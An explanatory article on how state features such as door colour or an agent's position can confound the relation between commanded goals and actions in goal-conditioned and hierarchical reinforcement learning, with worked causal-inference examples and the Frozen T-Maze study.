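# Confounding variables in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning policies

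## Goal-conditioned policies and the causal terms needed to study them

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a single agent to pursue many goals. The agent takes the current goal as an input, alongside its view of its surroundings, and changing the goal should change what it does.

A simulated robot in a corridor receives the goal "go left" and goes left. The door ahead of it is red, and in training the goal "go left" came up mostly in front of red doors. The robot may be following the goal, or it may have learned to turn left at red doors, in which case it would have gone left under any goal. Telling these apart is a causal question because they differ only in what the robot would have done under another goal, which watching this one corridor can't show.

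### States, actions and goals

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each time step it is in a state s, which for the corridor robot includes its position and the colour of the door. It takes an action a, such as a step to the left. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, which is higher for outcomes the designer wants. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, usually discounting later ones.

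A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) takes a goal g as an input alongside the current state s and gives the probability of each action a. Each goal has its own reward function. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats a goal as a condition that a state either meets or does not. In one task, a simulated robot arm pushes a box to a target position. The reward is −1 at every step until the box is within some tolerance of the target, and 0 once it is.

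Goals can be less specific than that. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) train agents in a version of the game Craftax with 512 goals, which range from standing next to a tree to crafting a diamond pickaxe. Many different states satisfy the same goal there, and one state can satisfy several goals. This makes it harder to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, because behaviour that reaches the goal the agent received may serve a different goal equally well.

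Early in training, an agent hardly ever reaches its goal, so the reward hardly ever varies and the agent has little to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues address this with hindsight relabelling, which trains the agent on a past trajectory as if the state it reached had been its goal. They give the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. The same movements would have scored if the net had been a little further to the right, so the algorithm stores a second copy of the attempt with that spot as the goal. In a toy task where the agent must flip the bits of a string until it matches a target, a standard algorithm solved strings of up to 13 bits, while the same algorithm with relabelling solved strings of 50.

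The trick is valid because the goal influences the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. The puck slides the same way whatever the player was aiming at. But the player's actions came from a policy pursuing the original goal, and that policy might have acted differently given the new one. This mismatch can introduce biases.

### Managers and workers

A policy's goal may come from a person or a random draw during training. In a hierarchical agent, it comes from another policy. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) motivates separating decisions into levels with the example of an ordinary day, in which a person moves muscles every few milliseconds while also deciding what to eat for lunch and what to do next in a career. Giving the large decisions their own level makes learning easier because the agent can trace a good or bad outcome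 to one of a few large choices instead of one of thousands of small ones.

*Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues, 2019) describes a common two-level version. The higher-level policy, the manager, takes the state as input and outputs a goal. The lower-level policy, the worker, selects an action at every step based on the state and that goal. Every k steps, the manager outputs a new goal based on the new state. With k = 10, the manager makes 50 decisions in a 500-step episode and the worker makes 500.

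The two levels learn from different rewards. The manager's reward comes from the environment. In a maze, for example, it might depend on the distance to the target position. The designer writes the worker's internal reward, r(s, g, s′), to encourage actions that satisfy the goal, where s′ is the state after the action. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) uses much the same arrangement. Its manager issues a displacement from the current state, and the worker's reward grows as it lands closer to the resulting target. The manager also receives an extra reward for goals that the worker reaches predictably. If the worker sometimes fails to get through a narrow doorway but reliably reaches a nearby hallway junction, the manager learns to choose the junction more often. The choice of goal then depends on both the surroundings and what the worker already does well in them.

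The worker's reward depends on the old state, the goal and the new state, but not on why the worker moved. A worker that turns left at red doors whatever its goal gets full reward each time the manager issues "go left" at a red door, so training on those episodes won't correct this behavior. Because the manager reads the same state as the worker, it can easily come to issue "go left" at red doors and seldom elsewhere.

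Klissarov and colleagues suggest that hierarchy could help people oversee capable agents. An observer can make little sense of the forces at a robot's joints, but can easily follow and correct a sequence of goals like "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". This benefit depends on the worker's actions responding to the manager's goals. If they respond to something else, an observer who reads the goals learns little about why the robot moved.

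### Commanded goals and learned goals

So far, "goal" has meant an input to the policy. A commanded goal is one that the policy receives from a person, an instruction or a manager. Matthews and colleagues likewise use "command a goal" to mean running the policy with that goal as its input. Anyone with access to the software can read a commanded goal exactly and replace it with another.

People also use "goal" for an outcome they attribute to a policy. A learned goal is an outcome that a trained policy pursues across changed situations without receiving it as an input. For example, if engineers moved a red door to the far end of the building and put furniture in the way, and a robot still reached it although nobody had ever entered "reach the red door" as a goal, that would be evidence of a learned goal. A robot that only turns left whenever it sees red has a habit, but not yet a learned goal.

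Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, makes a related distinction between commanded and latent goals within a single mathematical model. In some designs the goal comes from outside the agent. In others the agent selects its own goal, whose value is then recorded inside the agent but not in the environment. Both are commanded goals from the worker's perspective, because the worker receives an input that someone could overwrite. The goal may also be missing from the data, as when an analyst has only recordings of behaviour and wants to infer what goal the demonstrators were pursuing. Murphy then treats the goal as a latent explanation, an unobserved variable that the analyst estimates from the actions.

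A learned goal is a hypothesis about the policy that depends on assumptions. Murphy's model, for instance, requires a goal to persist until the agent finishes with it. Without a constraint like this, the estimated goal could change at every step, and an analyst could explain almost any behaviour by assigning a new goal to each action.

A policy can have a commanded goal and a learned goal at once. If an engineer changes a robot's input from "go left" to "go right", the commanded goal changes immediately, by definition. Only further experiments can show whether the robot's learned goal has also changed, or whether it ever had one.

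### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, build much of their theory from three small arrangements of arrows, and one of their examples concerns the temperature in a city, its ice cream sales and its violent crime. Temperature influences both sales and crime, and no arrow joins sales to crime:

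sales ← temperature → crime

In their toy equations, sales at one shop are four times the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and the number of crimes is a tenth of the temperature, each plus some random variation. A 90-degree day brings about 360 sales and 9 crimes, and a 50-degree day brings about 200 sales and 5 crimes. Sales predict crime rather well but don't cause it.

Temperature here is a common cause of the other two variables, which makes it a confounder of the relation between them. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, so they are associated whether or not one causes the other. Among days with the same temperature, the association disappears.

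If the city closes every ice cream shop, sales fall to zero but crime does not change. *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of the same book, treats the closure as surgery on the graph. An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it, so it removes every arrow into that variable and leaves the other arrows in place. Selecting days when sales happened to be low removes no arrows. Those days are mostly cold, so crime is low too.

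The notation distinguishes the two operations. P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases in which x happened to occur. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone set x in every case. For the corridor robot, P(left | g = "go left") is how often the robot turned left when the manager happened to issue "go left". P(left | do(g = "go left")) is how often it would turn left if an engineer fixed the goal at "go left" for every door, whatever its colour. If the robot always turns left at red doors and never at others, and the manager issues "go left" only at red doors, then the first probability is one and the second is no higher than the proportion of red doors.

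Causal questions in reinforcement learning often concern how actions affect rewards. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses this relationship to explain the difference between "seeing" and "doing". With a goal-conditioned policy, the question is instead whether the goal causes the action.

Pearl and colleagues require that an intervention have no side effects. For example, forcing a patient to take a drug against religious objections may affect recovery in ways that the drug does not. Commanded goals meet this condition unusually well because they do not influence how the environment behaves. An engineer can overwrite a robot's goal without changing the corridor, the door or the robot's position.

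### Mediators and colliders

A mediator lies on the way from a cause to its effect. In another of the textbook's examples a light switch determines whether a circuit is open or closed, and the circuit determines whether a bulb is lit:

switch → circuit → bulb

A switch controls a bulb by closing a circuit, but if we look only at cases in which the circuit is closed, the switch's position has no association with the bulb. Holding a mediator such as the circuit fixed therefore hides a real influence. Holding a common cause fixed also removes the association between its effects, but that association was misleading. The data look alike in both cases because the association between the outer variables vanishes once the middle one is fixed. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) uses the term Markov equivalence for graphs that share their observational implications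 in this way. Choosing between them requires knowledge of how the system works, or an intervention.

Mediators appear once a policy runs for more than one step. If the goal at the start of an episode is "go left", the robot takes a few steps left, and its new position influences its next action. An analyst who compares only moments when robots are in the same position will miss any influence the goal had through position.

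A collider is a common effect of two variables. Pearl and colleagues describe two fair coins and a bell that rings if at least one of them lands heads:

first coin → bell ← second coin

The coins are independent, but among the tosses after which the bell rang, meaning at least one coin landed heads, the first coin is heads with probability 2/3. If the second coin is tails, the first must be heads, and if the second is heads, the probability for the first drops back to 1/2. Selecting on the common effect makes the coins associated even though neither influences the other. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives the medical version, Berkson's paradox. If either of two unrelated diseases is enough to put someone in hospital, then hospital patients who have one disease are less likely to have the other. A researcher who keeps only successful robot episodes,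 when success depends on several things, also selects on a common effect.

### Backdoor paths

In larger graphs, some paths between a cause and an effect may not carry causal influence. A backdoor path between a supposed cause X and a supposed effect Y begins with an arrow into X. Such a path can make X and Y vary together, but it carries no influence from X because its first arrow points toward X.

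*The Effects of Interventions* works through a drug trial in which patients chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Gender influenced both that choice and the chance of recovery, which gives the backdoor path drug ← gender → recovery. In the pooled figures the drug looks harmful. Among men, however, 93% recovered with it and 87% without it, and among women 73% and 69%. Far more women than men took the drug, and women recovered less often either way. The remedy is to compare within each group and then average over the groups, weighting each by its share of the population:

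P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here z runs over the values of the confounder. The result is a recovery rate of about 83% if everyone took the drug and 78% if nobody did, so the drug helps.

An analyst can block a backdoor path by holding fixed a variable other than the confounder. In another of the chapter's examples, social and economic status influences both the decision to take a drug and the patient's weight, and weight influences recovery. Nobody recorded status, but weight lies on the backdoor path, so comparing patients of equal weight blocks it just as well. The analyst must avoid holding fixed anything that the drug influences, because that could hide part of the drug's effect. The analyst must also avoid holding fixed a collider if doing so opens a new path that nothing else blocks.

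Whether a goal has a backdoor path to the action depends on where the goal came from. Matthews and colleagues draw each training goal uniformly at random, without regard to the starting state. No arrow enters the goal in that case, just as none enters the treatment in a randomised trial. In the more general scheme that Andrychowicz and colleagues describe, each episode begins with a state and a goal from one joint distribution, and the two may well be related. With a manager the arrow is there by design, because choosing goals in the light of the state is the manager's job. If the worker also responds to the colour of the door, the graph contains

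goal ← door colour → action

next to the arrow from goal to action that the designer hoped to create. Overwriting the goal by hand removes the arrow from door colour to goal. If the robot's action then changes with the goal while everything else stays the same, the change can only have come through the goal.

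## How a state feature can confound a goal and an action

In a hierarchical agent, the manager and the worker both read the state. Kreidieh and colleagues write the manager as g ~ π_m(s) and the worker as a ~ π_w(s, g), where ~ means that the policy draws its output at random with the probabilities on the right. These two expressions determine the causal graph of a single decision. The manager's dependence on the state gives an arrow from S to G, and the worker's gives an arrow from S to A:

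G ← S → A, and possibly G → A

The last arrow, G → A, may not exist. The worker receives the goal as an input, but training can leave a network with weights that cancel an input out. Whether the arrow exists therefore depends on the trained worker and can't be determined from the system's design alone.

### The goal effect

The goal effect is the change in the worker's action probabilities when only the commanded goal changes by intervention and the state stays the same. For an action a, a state s and two goals g and g′, it is

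π(a | s, g) − π(a | s, g′)

If changing the goal never changes the probability of any action in any state, the worker ignores its goal. Finding no change in one state is much weaker evidence. In a corridor without side doors, "go to the kitchen" and "go to the library" may both require walking forward, so a worker that follows its goal perfectly would act the same way under either. The informative states are those in which the two goals require different actions. *InfoBot* (2019) deliberately trains agents to depend less on the goal by penalising a policy for using information about it. The policy then uses the goal where doing so improves reward enough and otherwise follows a default behaviour.

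Someone with the worker's software can compute the goal effect by running the policy twice. Someone with only a log of past episodes has to estimate it, and can use the adjustment formula from the drug trial with the goal in place of the drug:

P(a | do(g)) = Σ_s P(a | s, g) P(s)

*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) derives the general formula in three steps, which also apply to the worker. The first step averages over states in proportion to how often they occur, because overwriting the goal does not change the worker's current state. The second step replaces an overwritten goal with the same goal chosen by the manager. This is valid if nothing besides the recorded state influences both the goal and the action, and if the manager sometimes chooses that goal in that state. A memory shared by the manager and worker would violate the first condition unless the analyst counts it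 as part of the state. The third step assumes that a goal has the same effect whether a manager or an engineer entered it, which is safe when the worker receives only the goal itself.

### Red and blue doors

Suppose a robot meets red and blue doors equally often. Its manager picks "left" 90% of the time at red doors and "right" 90% of the time at blue ones. Its worker ignores the goal, and goes left 95% of the time at red doors and 5% of the time at blue ones. On average, 2,000 trials would come out like this:

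| Door | Goal | Trials | Went left | Went right | Did as told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | "left" | 900 | 855 | 45 | 95% |
| Red | "right" | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Blue | "left" | 100 | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Blue | "right" | 900 | 45 | 855 | 95% |

The worker did what it was told in 1,720 of the 2,000 trials, or 86%. It went left in 860 of the 1,000 trials with the goal "left", so P(left | G = left) is 0.86, and in 140 of the 1,000 with the goal "right", so P(left | G = right) is 0.14. On these figures the goal seems to matter a great deal. But the adjustment formula gives

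P(left | do(G = left)) = 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5

and exactly the same sum for do(G = right). The goal effect is zero.

Comparing trials within one door colour shows this without the formula. At red doors, the robot went left in 855 of 900 trials when told "left" and in 95 of 100 when told "right", which is 95% in both cases. At blue doors, it went left in 5% of trials under either instruction.

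A second worker ignores door colour and obeys the goal in 86% of trials at any door. It has the same success rate and the same two conditional probabilities as the first worker, but its goal effect is 0.72. The workers differ in the 200 trials where the manager departed from its habit, with the first obeying in 10 and the second in 172. The success rate barely reflects this difference because in nine of ten trials, obeying the goal and following the door colour lead to the same action.

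Confounding can also exaggerate a real effect. A hypothetical third worker always obeys when the goal agrees with the colour and obeys 60% of the time when they conflict. Changing its goal from "right" to "left" raises the probability of going left by 0.6 at either kind of door. In the pooled log, it goes left 96% of the time when told "left" and 4% of the time when told "right", a difference of 0.92. About a third of this apparent effect comes from the door's colour.

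### Overlap

Comparing the two goals within one door colour requires all four rows of the table. If the manager always picks "left" at red doors and "right" at blue ones, the two middle rows disappear. The action of the worker that ignores its goal then matches that goal in 95% of trials. A worker that ignores door colour and follows its goal 95% of the time would produce the same log, although its goal effect is 0.9 and the first worker's is zero.

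Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, call an effect identifiable if it is the same in any two models that fit the graph and produce the same observed data. These two workers produce the same data but have different goal effects, so the goal effect is unidentifiable from observation, however long the log. Chen and Darwiche note that adjusting for a single observed confounder works when every value of the cause has positive probability at every value of the confounder. This condition is called overlap, and *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) and much of the statistical literature also call it positivity.

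Without overlap, an analyst can still put bounds on the effect. In the deterministic example, nobody knows how often the robot would go left at a blue door if told "left", but that probability must be between 0 and 1, so P(left | do(G = left)) is between 0.475 and 0.975. By the same reasoning, P(left | do(G = right)) is between 0.025 and 0.525, so the goal effect is between −0.05 and 0.95. These bounds exclude very little. Zivich and colleagues suggest using such bounds or narrowing the question to cases that overlap, but this example has no such cases.

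A combination can be missing from the data because it is impossible or because the sample happened to miss it. In one illustrative table, all 15 people in one group took the treatment. It may be that nobody in that group could have gone without it, or that 1% could and the sample missed them, and the table would look the same either way. Similarly, if a manager picks "right" at 1% of red doors, a log of 50 red-door trials has a 61% chance of containing no such case. A longer log can fix this only if the manager sometimes picks "right" at red doors. With camera images, hardly any state occurs twice, so the analyst has to group similar states or fit a statistical model to fill the gaps, and the estimate is only as good as that grouping or model.

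A manager might never vary its goal. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022) describes a manager for the video game Pong that sets a higher score on the display as the goal and leaves the play to the worker. The logs would look similar whether the worker responds to that goal or plays well regardless of it. By contrast, the manager in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) emits a random goal with a small probability at every step. These random goals are meant for exploration, but they also create some overlap between the states in which different goals occur.

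### What a predictable goal is worth to a learner

The same correlation affects training, because a worker that can predict its goal from the state has little reason to learn to read it. Information theory can put a number on "little". The entropy H(G | S) is the average uncertainty about the goal that remains once the state is known. It is one bit if the manager tosses a fair coin in every state and zero if the state settles the goal. The conditional mutual information I(A; G | S) is the amount by which the action reduces that remaining uncertainty:

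I(A; G | S) = H(G | S) − H(G | S, A) ≤ H(G | S)

The inequality holds because the entropy after the minus sign cannot be negative. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(A; G | S) is also the amount by which the goal reduces uncertainty about the action once the state is known. For the manager that keeps to its habit 90% of the time,

H(G | S) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

With door colour held fixed, a worker's actions can share at most 0.47 bits of information with its goal under the 90% manager, even if the worker always follows its goal. The limit falls to 0.08 bits under a 99% manager and to zero under a deterministic one. The worker that ignores its goal shares zero bits under all three. If an analyst did not hold door colour fixed, they would find 0.42 bits of mutual information between this worker's actions and its goals under the 90% manager, all of it due to door colour.

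*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this bound to training. It considers policies that learn by imitating recorded robot actions, in data where the scene predicts the written instruction. The usual training loss for such a policy is high when the policy gives the recorded action a low probability. The lowest average loss a policy can reach is the entropy of the action given the policy's inputs. With the instruction as the goal, removing it from the inputs raises this minimum by exactly I(A; G | S), so the minimum barely rises when the scene almost fully predicts the instruction.

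Suppose the recordings in the corridor come from a demonstrator who obeyed every goal. A policy that uses the goal can reach zero loss. One that uses only the door color can reach 0.47 bits per trial with the 90% manager, 0.08 bits with the 99% manager, and zero with a deterministic manager, in which case the loss can't distinguish the two policies. If the worker is rewarded for obeying instead of trained to imitate, always turning left at red doors and right at blue ones earns full reward in 90% of trials with the 90% manager, so using the goal can increase its reward in at most the other 10%.

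Even if a shortcut adds little loss, training won't necessarily produce a policy that uses it. Xu and colleagues add that a policy that ignores the instruction is simpler, and they assume that learning settles on the simpler policy. This is plausible for neural networks, but it doesn't follow from the inequality. A network may well learn to close a gap of 0.47 bits but might not learn to close one of 0.01 bits.

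A goal can also be hard to predict and still carry little information about the next action. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) shows this for hindsight relabelling. When the relabelled goal is a state k steps ahead, it cannot carry more information about the current action as k grows, and it carries less when different routes lead to the same state. A robot can put three objects away in six different orders and end with the same arrangement, so the arrangement carries little information about which object it picked up first.

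To find out whether this changes what a policy learns, Zhou and colleagues trained policies on nearer or more distant goals, then tested them all on the same task with the same nearby subgoals from a perfect planner. Policies that had learned by imitation from distant goals did much worse than those trained on nearer goals. Policies trained by reinforcement learning were more robust. In both kinds, training on distant goals made the actions less sensitive to small changes in the goal and more sensitive to small changes in the state.

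Zhou and colleagues also replaced some of the training goals with unrelated states from the dataset. Unrelated goals are hard to predict from the current state, so H(G | S) is high, yet sensitivity to the goal fell here too. The recorded actions were unrelated to those goals, so a policy that imitated the actions could learn nothing from the goals. Drawing goals at random therefore encourages a worker to use them only if the actions rewarded or imitated during training depend on the goals.

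### Confounders and other explanations

In the example, door colour is a confounder for the analyst because it influences both the manager's goal and the worker's action. It is also a proxy feature for the worker, which uses it in place of the goal. Confounding depends on how the data were collected, while reliance on a proxy is a property of the policy, so only the confounding disappears if an engineer starts choosing goals by tossing a coin. The worker still turns left at red doors, and it now follows the goal only half the time.

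VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, count a variable as a confounder if it precedes the exposure and belongs to some minimal set of variables that removes the confounding when held fixed. A confounder can therefore be a variable that helps block the path from a common cause without being a common cause itself. They reject the traditional definition, a variable associated with both the exposure and the outcome, because adjusting for such a variable can introduce bias, as it does when the variable is a collider. They call a variable that reduces the bias without removing it a surrogate confounder. For example, if the log omitted door colour but recorded the carpet, and carpets matched doors in most corridors, comparing trials with the same carpet would remove some of the bias.

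Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, keep the simpler definition of a confounder, a common cause, for teaching. Door colour is a confounder by either definition. The goal is like the city's ice cream sales in that it predicts the action well, but changing it has no effect on the action because the worker ignores it.

A mediator can produce data similar to those produced by a confounder. For example, the position a robot has reached by following its goal is correlated with both the goal and the action, as door colour is. But holding position fixed hides part of the goal's effect on the action instead of removing a bias.

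An effect modifier is a variable that the size of the goal effect depends on. For example, a worker might follow its goal in good light and turn at random in the dark. Light need not influence which goal the manager picks, and choosing goals at random won't remove the difference, because it is a property of the policy. A worker that follows its goal at red doors and does the opposite at blue ones can have an average goal effect of zero, even though it responds to its goal every time. It is therefore safer to report the effect for each kind of state as well as the average.

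A policy that cannot carry out a goal can produce the same results as one that ignores it. A robot with a jammed wheel may steer right when told "right" and still drift left. The goal affects its motor commands, but an observer who records only its direction of travel will miss this. Alternatively, the robot may never have learned to turn right, in which case changing the goal changes nothing, even though the robot isn't following another feature instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of this problem for managers and workers, where a bad outcome may be due to a poor goal or to a worker that failed to execute a good one. A third possibility is that the worker was responding to something other than the goal.

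These explanations can combine. The manager in *S3* earns extra reward for goals that the worker reaches predictably. If such a manager learns to avoid "right" because the wheel is jammed, the jam affects both the goal and the robot's movement, so it becomes a confounder too.

### Effects at one moment and over an episode

The goal effect as defined above is a direct effect, because it holds the current state fixed. A manager's goal usually lasts for several steps, so it can also affect actions through the states that the robot reaches. Suppose a robot reads its goal only at a fork and then follows the walls of whichever branch it has entered. Overwriting the goal five steps past the fork changes nothing, so the direct effect there is zero. But overwriting it before the fork changes every later action, so the goal's total effect on the action five steps past the fork is large.

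When the analyst has only a log, the total and direct effects of the goal need different adjustments. To estimate the total effect, the analyst holds fixed the state in which the manager chose the goal and lets everything after it vary. To estimate the direct effect at a later step, the analyst holds fixed the worker's state at that step, which excludes any influence the goal had on the action by changing that state.

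*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of direct effect. A controlled direct effect holds the intermediate variable at a value the experimenter picks, while a natural direct effect holds it at the value it would have had under the original treatment. Pearl's example is a drug that works only alongside aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The drug's natural direct effect on the untreated patient is zero because the patient takes no aspirin without treatment, but its controlled direct effect with aspirin present is nonzero.

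A robot can be in the same position as that patient. Suppose it reaches a second fork, where it reads its goal again, only if told "left". Otherwise it ends up in a passage with one way forward. With "right" as the baseline goal, the natural direct effect in that passage is zero, but an engineer who placed the robot at the second fork would find a controlled direct effect. Pearl notes that natural effects are hard to measure in people, because the same patient would have to be observed both with and without treatment. This is much easier in a simulator, where an engineer can run an episode under one goal, save the state, and query the worker from that state with another goal.

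In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide the total effect of an action into the part that comes through agents' later decisions and the part that comes through the state. In one simulated case, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient who does not recover. A different treatment at step 10 would have had an estimated 82% chance of success. About 46% of the effect of changing that treatment came through the clinician's and the assistant's later decisions, and about 54% through the patient's condition.

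Their method also shows how much such a division depends on its definitions. In a grid world, a language model instructs two trained actors. Triantafyllou and colleagues force one actor to pick up a green object instead of the pink one it was told to fetch, and the language model responds with a new delivery instruction. The method credits that actor with all the effect that passes through agents. It credits the language model with none because the language model cannot change the environment directly, so a planner can score zero even if the actor follows every instruction.

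### The learner's causal question

An evaluator asks whether the goal caused the action. A learner mostly needs to know whether the action caused the outcome, and different variables can confound that relation. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a task called Windy Corridor, with a short passage beside lava and a longer safe route. The wind changes at every step and the learner cannot observe it. If whoever recorded the data could feel the wind and took the short passage only in calm moments, the data would make the passage look safe:

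action ← wind → outcome

Overwriting the learner's goal does not test for this bias, because a policy trained on the recordings might follow every goal and still take the passage beside the lava to get there. A policy could also model the wind accurately but ignore its goal.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) uses "intervention" in another sense. In one example, an agent must collect wood and stone before it can make a pickaxe. An intervention on the subgoal "stone" means that the agent has stone, and Khorasani and colleagues use such interventions to discover what stone makes possible. Commanding the goal "get stone" is a different intervention. The two are nearly the same if the worker reliably gets stone when told to, which Khorasani and colleagues require before they treat a subgoal as controllable.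 But a worker that collects stone whatever its goal would also meet this requirement, even though its goal effect could be zero.

### Building the goal into the worker

A designer might try to use the network's structure to rule out a worker whose actions don't depend on the goal, as Vezhnevets and colleagues do in FeUdal Networks. The manager outputs a goal vector that represents a direction of change in an internal description of the state. The network adds up the most recent goals and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix to get a shorter vector w of 16 numbers. From its own observations, the worker produces 16 numbers for each possible action. The network multiplies these by the corresponding numbers in w and adds up the products to score the action. Actions with higher scores get higher probabilities.

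A layer like the one that produces w normally adds a constant vector, called a bias, to its result. With a bias, training could shrink the matrix to zero, so that w would be the same for every goal and the worker could choose actions from its observations alone. Vezhnevets and colleagues leave the bias out. If the matrix then shrinks to zero, w is also zero, so every action scores zero and the worker acts at random. They conclude that the projection can never produce a constant non-zero vector, and that the manager's goal therefore always influences the policy.

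The conclusion holds if goals can point in any direction, but a manager may use only a few directions, and these may share a component. For example, if "left" is the vector (0.8, 0.6) and "right" is (0.8, −0.6), and we ignore the summing over steps, a matrix that keeps only the first number turns both goals into 0.8, a constant that can replace the missing bias. Suppose the worker multiplies this constant by 3.7 for the action "left" and by 0 for "right" at red doors, and swaps the two multipliers at blue doors. Like the worker in the red-door example, it then goes left about 95% of the time at red doors and 5% at blue ones, whichever goal it receives, even though its network has no bias.

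If an engineer enters the reverse vector, (−0.8, −0.6), this worker will change course because every score changes sign. The goal therefore influences the policy. But following a goal requires responding in the way it specifies, and a robot that turns right at a red door because a score became negative isn't doing that.

In FeUdal Networks, the worker's reward encourages it to follow the manager's goals. The worker receives the full reward from the environment plus an internal reward, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, when the state changes in the direction of the goal. It can therefore get reward by playing the game well without following its goals. When Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the worker on the internal reward alone, the agent performed worse than the full version. They also tested a version with no internal reward, in which the manager learned its goals from the worker's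 training signal. The projection still connected those goals to the actions, but the researchers say such goals have no meaning beyond being internal variables of the network.

For the full version, they intervened on the goal directly. In the submarine game Seaquest, they recorded the manager's goals during play, picked one, and fed it to the worker as a constant input for a whole episode. Different goals kept the submarine in different parts of the screen, and one made it swim up for air. This is good evidence that the goal has a total effect on the worker's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the worker followed its goals, because the maps of where the submarine went do not compare its movement with the direction each goal specified.

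## Position and history as substitutes for the goal

In the red-door example, the manager's habits linked the goal to the colour of the door. An agent can also create such a link itself. If it goes to different places under different goals, its position comes to indicate the goal, and the agent can then act on its position alone.

### The Frozen T-Maze

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrated this in a small grid maze, the Frozen T-Maze. In the starting cell, the agent sees a green or purple signal that determines which of two exits at the far end is correct. The reward is +1 for the correct exit, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent sees its location throughout but the signal only at the start, so the signal is in effect a commanded goal that the agent has to remember. Its network receives a stack of recent observations, which still includes the signal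 when the agent reaches the exits on a direct trip.

The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that uses only episodes its current policy has just produced. Several shortest routes lead to each exit, but the agents settled on one route per colour, moving up at once on green and down at once on purple. After the start, the two routes shared no cells, so an agent in the upper row had always seen green.

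The test version of the maze has a patch of ice in the middle that makes an agent slide between the upper and lower rows. Over ten runs, the average return on the ice rose early in training and then fell as the agents committed to their two routes, although they still solved the maze without ice. Suau and colleagues show the fall as a learning curve but don't report its size. An agent earns two points less for a wrong exit than for the right one, and one that slides across and then chooses its exit by its row always takes the wrong one.

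They call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation. The ice is new, but it produces a situation that is also possible in the ordinary maze, where an agent could see green and walk to the lower row, although it never does so any more. Their everyday example is an office robot that either fetches coffee or makes copies. It normally reaches the coffee machine by a corridor. When the corridor is blocked, it goes through the printer room and comes back with copies, because during training it entered that room only to make copies.

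### How a good policy creates the correlation

If an agent wanders at random, its location carries no information about the signal, and predicting the reward at an exit requires both. Once green sends the agent up and purple sends it down, the graph contains the path

location ← first action ← signal → reward

This is a backdoor path, with the signal as the common cause. Being at the upper exit predicts a reward but doesn't make that exit the correct one. The arrow from the signal to the first action exists only because of the policy. An optimal policy can include this arrow but doesn't have to. Other shortest routes share cells, and an agent that used them would still need the signal where they diverge.

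The formal definition compares two predictions. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that a policy uses, such as location alone. A policy π confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the probability of the next representation. The left side is the reward when the agent reaches those feature values by following π. On the right, someone sets the features to those values, and the rest of the state can be anything compatible with them, whether or not π would ever lead there. At the green exit the left side is +1. The right side is +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

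Suau and colleagues also prove a theorem about representations that leave out necessary features. In the maze, signal and location together are enough to predict rewards and transitions in every state, and both are needed. If a policy makes a smaller set of features sufficient in the states it visits, that policy confounds the smaller set. Otherwise, the smaller set would be sufficient in every state, and the larger set would contain a feature that isn't needed.

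The theorem gives the conditions under which an agent can ignore the signal without performing worse, but it does not show that agents will ignore it. To test this, the researchers swapped the goal at every cell of the maze. They gave the trained network each stack of observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap strongly affected these probabilities at the top right, near the exits. After 100,000 steps, it affected them only at the start. The agents had learned to use the signal where the choice of exit arises, and then stopped using it there.

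### Whether the agent still acts for the goal

Like the robot that reads its goal only at a fork, the maze agent uses the signal once and then acts on its location. The signal therefore has a total effect on the agent's later actions but no direct effect.

One can argue that this agent still acts for its goal but stores the goal somewhere unusual. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalize how an environment can serve as memory. An observation is an artifact of an earlier one if seeing it guarantees that the earlier one occurred, as a folded page corner guarantees that the reader once saw that page unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without losing any information about the next one. On this view, the maze agent records the signal by walking up or down and reads it back at the end.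 If ice changes that record, the agent is still trying to reach the right exit, just as a person would be if someone had switched their notes.

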